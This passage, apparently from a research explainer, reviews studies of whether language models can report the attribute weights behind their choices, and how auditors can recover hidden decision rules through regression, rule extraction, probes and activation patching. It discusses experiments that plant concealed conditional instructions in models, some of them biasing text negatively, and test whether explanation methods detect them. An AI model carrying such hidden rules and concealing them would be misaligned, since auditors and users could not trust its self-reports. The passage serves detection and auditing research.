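where $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. A negative weight means that less is better, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, on 5,000 choices, 50 by each decision maker. The examples did not include the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each decision maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. In ten further requests per decision maker, they showed the model two options and asked it to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without making a choice. They averaged the ten reports.

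The table gives the correlations, with 95% intervals where the study provides them. The last row comes from a second experiment, which added training on accurate reports.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and measured | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Measured and reported | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| Measured and reported by the original model | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
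| Measured and reported, after training on reports | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |

The fine-tuned models' reports therefore contained information about their weights, but a correlation of 0.54 still allows considerable error. If the reported and actual weights both followed bell curves centred on zero, a report would give the correct direction of an attribute's influence about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

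### How well the choices reveal the weights

The researchers know the weights they tried to teach the models, but not exactly what weights the models learned. Both imperfect learning and error in the regression could therefore have lowered the correlation between target and measured weights, which was 0.84.

A rough calculation helps separate the two. A very simple way to estimate weights is to subtract the rejected option's values from the chosen option's values and add up these differences over all the choices. If the choices follow a weighted sum exactly and the attributes vary independently, the result correlates with the true weights at about

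$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi(k-1)}{2n}}}$$

for $k$ attributes and $n$ choices. With five attributes and 50 choices, this is 0.94. A regression should do at least as well, so much of the shortfall to 0.84 probably comes from what GPT-4o learned.

Error in the measured weights also lowers the reports' score, because reports can't match random error. If GPT-4o had learned the targets perfectly, the whole shortfall would be measurement error, and its reports would correlate with its true weights at 0.54/0.84, or 0.64. Even on this assumption, which favors the reports, they are a much worse guide to the weights than the regression is.

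A bank can test its regression without training a language model by writing a short program that approves loans using fixed weights, running it on the planned test cases, and checking whether the regression recovers those weights. If the regression fails on this program, it is very unlikely to work on a language model.

### Why the weights are random and the conversations separate

With ordinary preferences, a model can describe its weights well by guessing what most people value. Random weights make such guesses useless, since about half the decision makers who care about noise prefer more of it.

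However, fine-tuning might not completely replace a model's original preferences, and common sense could then still help the model guess those that remained. Plunkett and colleagues checked this by asking the original models the same questions. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the fine-tuned models' weights, so common sense can explain very little of the 0.54 correlation.

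The models also reported their weights in separate conversations from the ones where they made their choices. Otherwise they could have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, much as observers inferred other people's weights in the study of home choices.

### Training on accurate reports

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on accurate reports for 50 of the decision makers, with one example for each. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The 95% interval for the overall improvement was 0.16 to 0.29. Because every decision maker's weights were random, the training examples gave no information about the weights in the test. That information must already have been in the models, and the extra training brought more of it into their reports.

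The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers in this training, although the models had learned slightly different weights. The differences probably reflected ordinary preferences that had survived the fine-tuning. Training the models to report those differences could have raised their scores for the wrong reason, by teaching them to mention common sense.

The third experiment tested weights that no one had instilled. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new decision makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, using the preferences they already associated with each character. Training on reports for the original 100 decision makers raised the correlation between reported and measured weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall improvement was 0.21 to 0.35.

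This result matters most in practice, because a bank wants to know about weights it didn't choose. But it is also the hardest to interpret, because the weights are no longer random. The training may have made the models better at reporting sensible preferences in general, rather than their own weights. Comparing GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's weights would help test this.

Some of the gain in both experiments could come from the model learning what the scale means. A model asked how heavily it weighs noise may answer 80 to indicate that noise matters a lot. If it tends to choose quieter options, though, the regression gives −80. Examples with negative weights would correct this misunderstanding without giving the model any better access to its decisions. A tester could see how much this correction contributes by comparing the weights without their signs.

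### Access to the process or a learned self-description

Fine-tuning a model to make risky choices could also teach it that it is risk-seeking. It could then report this correctly without using anything that affects its choices, and would still do so if the risk-seeking disappeared. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this *causal bypassing* and apply the concern to Plunkett's own experiment. They argue that such stored knowledge is more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a correct self-description for every situation.

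Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature but agree that it leaves this possibility open. They also note that the reports concern stable preferences, not the computation behind any one decision.

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. Comsa and Shanahan, quoted in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, require a report to be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. Singh and colleagues also require the report to come from the model's representation of its own processing, which must be separate from the processing itself. Accurate reports alone can't show that a model meets this requirement.

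*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard that is easier to apply to weights. A model's report has to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation. Reports of the instilled weights would probably fail this test. If the choices follow a weighted sum exactly, an outsider could use the simple method above to recover the weights from ten choices per decision maker, with a correlation of about 0.78. The ten reports took the same number of requests and reached 0.54, or about 0.75 after training. Each choice is also a much shorter answer than a list of five numbers. Asking a loan model for its weights is therefore a poor substitute for measuring them if the bank can send it as many test applications as it likes.

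Lindsey (2026) is more optimistic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The paper cites an experiment in which a single *steering vector*, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, made the model risk-seeking, and the model could still describe this tendency. Lindsey concludes that such self-knowledge comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But a vector that makes risk more prominent everywhere could change the model's choices and its self-description separately, which is the same bypassing problem.

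Morris and Plunkett thought one of Lindsey's own experiments avoided the problem. Lindsey added patterns for particular concepts to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. A pattern for "bread" has nothing to do with being injected, so it seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" directly. In the comments on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a reader objected that the model might answer "yes" just to get a chance to talk about bread. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model answering "no" could also talk about a concept, and got similar results.

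Singh and colleagues found a different problem. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too, so the models may only detect that something is unusual. These results don't show whether a model can detect how much weight it gives to income.

### Replications on Qwen and Gemma

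In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the preference training on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned the target preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and measured weights. But only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with the weights, which the researchers can't fully explain.

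Before this training, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance, and the larger models did so more accurately. Atkinson and colleagues think common sense guided both the models' choices and their reports. Training on choices then changed the models' choices and made most of the models' reports less accurate. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its past lending decisions should therefore retest the model's explanations afterwards.

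The researchers followed one 32-billion-parameter model through its training. After 1,000 steps, its measured weights correlated with the targets at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the measured weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had included no reports. The 0.83 is higher than GPT-4o's figure even after GPT-4o's report training, but it partly reflects selection, because the researchers had tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one with the highest average of choice and report accuracy.

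Size alone didn't guarantee a high report correlation in Gemma 4 either. Among the runs of the 31-billion-parameter model with a choice correlation of at least 0.9, some had a report correlation of at least 0.8, and the rest had one of 0.3 or lower. A tester who checked only the choices could not have distinguished these two groups.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that the choices and reports depend on the same stored preferences. A language model processes text in a series of layers, of which Qwen3-14B has 40. The model's reports were inaccurate when the researchers trained all 40 layers, and markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers gave correlations near or below zero. The accuracy of the reports therefore depended on where the model stored its preferences, as one would expect if the model draws on those preferences when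 it reports them, but can do so only when they are stored in the earlier layers.

The researchers also took the 32-billion-parameter model at 1,000 and 3,000 training steps and taught each version the preferences of one new character at a time. They kept 32 pairs in which the later version reported accurately and the earlier one didn't. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the patterns are identical.

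Intervening on the parameters gave a similar result. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the full model's behaviour returned on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share. These results make it less likely that the models' self-descriptions are completely separate from their choices, because there would then be no obvious reason for the two to share parameters.

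However, all 32 accurate models started from the later version and all 32 inaccurate ones from the earlier, so something else that changed between 1,000 and 3,000 steps could explain the difference. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier version, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.20 (interval 0.01 to 0.38). A bank can't yet use the measure to determine whether a particular explanation is accurate.

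It is also unclear how far these results apply to natural preferences in the newest systems. Plunkett and colleagues used models from 2024, and the replications used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Freedman and Toni tested natural preferences in newer models, including GPT-5-mini, but without known weights they could not settle the disagreements between named attributes and main drivers.

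### Recovering planted rules

The invented decision makers all used weighted sums, the form that logistic regression assumes. Real policies may include thresholds and exceptions. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted more complicated rules and tested whether *global explanation methods*, which summarise a model's behaviour over many cases, could find them.

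Sovrano had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, explain thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model first scored the topics from 1 to 5 on 11 features, such as how common or positive they were. A program then added an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic's scores met a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

- Explain topics with the top score for commonness in several paragraphs, and all others in one sentence.
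- Explain uncommon but fairly positive topics in several paragraphs, and describe the most positive of these in subjective, negative terms.
- Do the same, but also use convoluted language for topics whose interdisciplinarity score is 1, 3 or 5.

The explanation methods received only the topics' scores and measurements of the resulting texts, such as length, readability and subjectivity. Each model had 14 planted rules, for a total of 70, counting each combination of a condition and an affected measurement as one rule.

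One method, RuleFit, builds many small decision trees, turns every path through them into a rule, and uses a penalised regression to keep the rules that predict best. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, does the same but builds the trees mainly from features with large Shapley values and puts a smaller penalty on rules that use those features. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one.

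| Instructions | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Second set | 8 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Third set | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All | 22 of 70 (31%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |

An ordinary decision tree found none of the planted rules exactly. Shapley values by themselves can show which features matter, but not the thresholds or how the features combine. RuleSHAP did worst on the third set, probably because a single range of scores can't include 1, 3 and 5 while excluding 2 and 4.

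Exact matching exaggerates the gap between the methods for some purposes, because a rule can have different thresholds or an extra condition and still select nearly the same topics. Sovrano compared the topics that each top-ranked rule selected with those that had triggered the planted instruction, and found a median correlation of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. An auditor who wants to know which applicants a hidden rule affects could use either method, since RuleSHAP's advantage is mainly in stating the rule correctly.

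Planted instructions need no training, but they are a poor test of self-reports because a model can repeat an instruction from its prompt. They also give a known rule only if the model follows them. The strength of the association between commonness and length, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.87 in GPT-4o mini. A method might miss a planted rule because the rule had little effect on the texts.

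The test was also easier than a real audit because the methods received the exact scores that had triggered the instructions, whereas an auditor has to guess which features a model uses. A bank can make its own test more realistic by planting a rule that depends on postcode and then leaving postcode off the list of features it gives the method. If the method attributes the effect to income with a narrow margin of error, it could mislead the bank in the same way about its real loan model.

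## What the measured weights say about the process inside the model

The invented decision makers in the preference-training experiments added up weighted attributes, so a regression on their choices had the right form. Nobody knows whether a real loan model decides that way. It might use income first and consider other facts only when income doesn't decide the outcome. Even then, a regression fitted to its decisions would produce weights that might predict its next decisions well.

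### Predicting a judge without describing the process

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, made this point with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a clinician's judgements always equal X + Y, the sum of two positive test scores. They also always equal

$$\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2 + 2XY}$$

because the expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$. The first formula only adds, while the second squares, multiplies and takes a root. No collection of judgements could favour one over the other, so even perfect prediction doesn't show that anyone has discovered the mental process.

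Hoffman called a regression on someone's judgements a *paramorphic representation*, meaning that it can be accurate at one level of description and leave another level unspecified. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so the same chemical formula describes both, but their crystals have different structures, and a mineralogist can tell them apart with optical tests.

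One of Hoffman's examples was a psychologist, D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described looking for patterns, such as two scores that mattered only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman wrote an equation that followed this description, with products of paired scores and extra weight on extreme values. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at 0.88, but the predictions of a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91.

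Hoffman had to translate D's description into an equation, and a poor translation could explain the lower figure, so the result doesn't establish that D simply added up the scores. Later work on other data gives another reason for caution. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgements collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl and found nonlinear equations that fitted better than the weighted sum. Earlier researchers had missed the nonlinearity because they lacked good equations for it.

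### A weighted sum and a checklist

Suppose two models each choose which of two applicants gets a loan. Each applicant either has or lacks each of three things: a high income, savings and long employment. The first model adds 4 points for income, 3 for savings and 2 for employment, then picks the applicant with the higher total. The second uses a checklist, picking the applicant with the higher income, comparing savings only if incomes are equal, and comparing employment only if savings are equal too.

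The eight kinds of applicant form 28 pairs, and the two models make the same choice in 27 of them. They differ only when one applicant has just a high income (4 points) and the other has both savings and long employment (5 points). The adding model picks the second applicant and the checklist model picks the first. A tester who draws ten pairs at random has about a 70% chance of missing this pair, but one who looks for it can tell the models apart with one decision, or a few if the models are inconsistent.

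That decision rules out only one set of points. A model that adds 4, 2 and 1 points makes the same choice as the checklist in all 28 pairs, so a tester can't distinguish the checklist from every weighted sum using yes-or-no features. The tester can do so using features that vary in amount, such as income and savings. Suppose the checklist treats incomes within £5,000 of each other as equal. The tester gives applicant A £10,000 more in savings than applicant B, raises B's income until the model switches to B, then repeats the test with a £20,000 savings advantage. A model that follows the checklist switches at an income gap of £5,000 both times, while a model that uses a weighted sum needs twice as large an income gap the second time.

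People often use shortcuts like this one, as most participants did in the study of home and film choices.

### Equal weights often predict well

Even when a decision maker does add up the features, good predictions can leave the weights uncertain. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of choosing weights to predict outcomes. Some weights were fitted by regression to the outcomes, and others to the predictions of human judges. Two other kinds were not fitted: random weights, which had the right signs but arbitrary sizes, and equal weights, which treated every feature alike once all were on a common scale. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes, measured on new cases for the weights fitted to outcomes.

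| Outcome | Fitted to outcomes | Fitted to judges | Random | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.57 | 0.50 and 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The two figures for grades come from two groups of judges. Overall, the judges' weights predicted no better than random weights, so an equation can predict an outcome reasonably well without capturing anything distinctive about the judge's priorities.

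The regression on outcomes clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where it had 861 patients and 11 test scores. For grades, it had 90 students and 10 measures. Dawes estimated that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per feature to beat equal weights. So equal weights did well partly because the fitted weights were noisy. The rest of their success comes from what Dawes calls a *flat maximum*: moving the weights away from their best values barely changes the predictions.

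These studies predicted outcomes, not decisions, but the same mathematics applies to a loan model. Take one model that gives income twice the weight of postcode, and another that does the reverse. If the features correlate at $r$, the two models' scores correlate at

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.80 when the features are unrelated, as Dawes notes, and 0.98 when $r$ is 0.8, as in the original loan example. If the features follow bell curves and the models choose between random pairs of applicants, they agree on 80% of pairs in the first case and 93% in the second. A regression could therefore have a model's priorities backwards and still predict 93% of its choices in the second case.

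Equal weights did much worse than fitted ones in Freedman and Toni's data, partly because the researchers used only trade-offs. This produced a slight negative correlation, at which the two opposite policies above would agree on only about 76% of pairs, so wrong weights are easier to notice.

Predictive accuracy should therefore come with intervals on the weights. In a linear regression on two features that correlate at 0.8, the interval for the difference between their weights is three times as wide as the interval for their total:

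$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.8}{0.2}} = 3$$

The bank might learn that income and postcode together matter a great deal, but not which matters more. An interval for the difference between their weights shows this uncertainty. Changing only the postcode in a new set of applications can resolve it, because the effect should be larger if the model relies more on postcode than on income.

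Intervals don't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. A regression on enough of the checklist model's decisions could produce narrow intervals around weights that the model never uses.

### Prediction, rationale and explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should claim only what their evidence supports. For language models that predict and explain human decisions, it separates three achievements. *Decision prediction* means getting the choices right, and accuracy on new cases is enough to support it. *Rationale generation* means producing a plausible account of a choice, which readers can judge. *Decision explanation* means giving an account that tracks what produced the choice, and neither accuracy nor plausibility establishes that.

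Wang asks researchers who claim an explanation to specify what it is supposed to track and to find evidence suited to that target. The evidence must also distinguish the explanation from weaker alternatives, such as a good predictor with a persuasive story attached. The claim should cover only the tasks and populations tested.

A tester can apply the same standard to Freedman and Toni's regressions. They predicted language models' choices well, getting about 80% right when the models' own inconsistency left little room to do better. A tester could turn a main driver into a rationale, such as "the model chose drug B because it is more effective". That rationale sounds reasonable, but its plausibility is not evidence of how the model chose.

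Whether the regression also explains the choices depends on what it is meant to explain. There is some direct evidence that changing the main driver would often change the choice. In Freedman and Toni's removal test, removing the measured driver changed more choices than removing the attribute the model had named. This supports a limited claim about the influence of parts of the prompt, although four in ten choices stayed the same when their supposed driver was removed.

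The 80% accuracy is much weaker evidence for the claim that the models add up all four attributes. The same regression, with weights in the ratio 27:9:3:1, would perfectly fit a model that checked the attributes in a fixed order. Weights closer together than that would be evidence against a fixed order, but not against a model that decides by safety alone on 60% of problems and by efficacy alone on the rest.

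Wang suggests testing for rules of this kind with cases where features conflict. In the earlier drug example, doubling drug B's advantage in efficacy cut how often the model chose the safer drug A from 60% to 40%. A model that switches between single attributes would choose A 60% of the time either way, because its choice doesn't depend on the size of an advantage. Freedman and Toni's predictions did not improve when they gave one-level and two-level advantages separate weights, which is some evidence against such switching.

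### A lens model with an internal stage

The original lens model has a single step from cues to judgement, because researchers could not observe a clinician's internal processing. With an open language model, they can record and change every internal state. Laubrock, in the study of German texts by people and AI, therefore divides the judge into two stages, either of which could cause a bad answer. The model first turns a text into an internal representation (*encoding*), then turns that representation into an answer (*readout*).

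The November 2026 study covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families. It also covers their *post-trained* versions, which developers trained further to act as assistants. Laubrock gave the models chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The score for each answer compares the probabilities of the two answer words, averaged over both orders of the options.

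To measure what the models represented, Laubrock trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the author from a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The probes faced texts from sources they had not seen in training. Laubrock reports the results as a sensitivity, $d'$, which converts into the share of human–AI pairs that a judge puts in the right order:

$$\text{share} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

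Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and guessing scores 50%.

| Texts | Typical probe | Answers of the six post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 83% | 28% to 58% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 24% to 52% |
| Textbook summaries | Over 99% | 36% to 68% |

The internal states therefore contained information that most of the answers did not reflect, and several models ordered the texts backwards. A general tendency to answer "human" can't cause this reversal, because it shifts every text's score equally.

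A classifier that used only word frequencies ordered 89% of the chat pairs correctly, so the probes may not have detected anything sophisticated. No single sign of AI writing works everywhere, since probes trained on two of the models' representations of the newspaper segments typically ordered only about 37% of the chat pairs correctly. A model could score below 50% by applying a fixed criterion for AI writing to the wrong kind of text.

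Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, but raised it on a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the Apertus base model, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the model's own answers put only about 27% of pairs in the right order. After the first stage of post-training, the answers put every pair in the right order.

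### How a model can represent a feature and barely use it

An internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. Close to the end of the computation, the score for an answer is roughly a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot h$. Suppose that a feature corresponds to a direction $u$ of length 1 in this list. Moving the state a distance $\delta$ along that direction changes the score by

$$\delta\,(w \cdot u) = \delta\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$$

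where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature's direction and the direction that determines the answer. If the two are at right angles, the cosine is zero. A probe could then read the feature perfectly although changing it at this point had no effect on the answer. At 84 degrees, a shift has about a tenth of the effect it would have at zero degrees.

Laubrock found a large gap of this kind in a third task, deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine. Probes ordered 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, while the models' answers ordered 50% to 73% correctly. In a closer analysis, the post-trained models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no relation to the truth. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue, so a regression on their answers would correctly give the pronouns little weight.

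Similarly, a probe might recover applicants' ethnicity from the internal states of a bank's loan model because their files contain names, but this would not show that ethnicity affects the model's decisions.

### Testing whether a represented feature causes the decision

To test whether an internal state affects the answer, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs one version of a model, copies some of its internal states into another version, and lets the second version finish the computation. Laubrock did this with the base and post-trained versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 on the textbook summaries. Halfway through the network, copying the states for the words of the text changed nothing, while copying the states for the question and the answer cue transferred essentially the whole difference between the versions.

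At that depth, the difference therefore came from how the models read out the text. In earlier layers, readout explained only part of the difference. Some of the difference in Apertus came from how the model represented the text, and in OLMo 2 the representation of the negated statement accounted for up to 82% of the improvement. So post-training can change both how a model encodes text and how it reads it out.

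Laubrock also changed the readout by training. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles to OLMo 2's training data raised its score on the newspaper segments from 48% to 94%, while its score on chat messages fell from 51% to 34%. Probes showed almost no change in how the model represented the texts.

Interventions could help tell apart the two loan models that both favour certain postcodes, one by matching them to a list and the other by estimating wealth. If a researcher found the direction for estimated wealth and shifted it without changing the postcode, only the second model's decision should change.

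Such tests can mislead because an intervention can act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. When Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, some of the hybrids judged better or worse than both originals. Patching also shows where a difference is but not how the model computed it, so patching alone would not distinguish a weighted sum from a checklist. The patching results for authorship come from only two models, and those for negation from four. A bank that rents a model through a provider usually can't run these tests, because it has no access to the model's internal states.

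### When the pattern of decisions is enough

Many audits don't need to identify the process. If two applicants differ only in postcode and the bank refuses one, that applicant is treated the same whether the model added points, followed a checklist or estimated wealth. To find out how often this happens, an auditor needs suitable applications and a good measurement of the postcode's effect. Hoffman would probably have agreed, since he held that a mathematical model doesn't have to resemble what goes on inside the judge if it predicts well and leads to testable conclusions. Wang's standard also allows such an audit, provided the auditor claims to have measured only a pattern of decisions, not the process behind it.

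The process matters more when the applications change. If the bank starts recording applicants' wealth, a model that used postcode to estimate wealth may stop relying on postcode, while one with a list of favoured districts may keep relying on it. The bank can't tell from the old weights which will happen. It could try to find out by examining the model's internal states, but it will usually be easier to add wealth to a set of test applications and measure the weight on postcode again.
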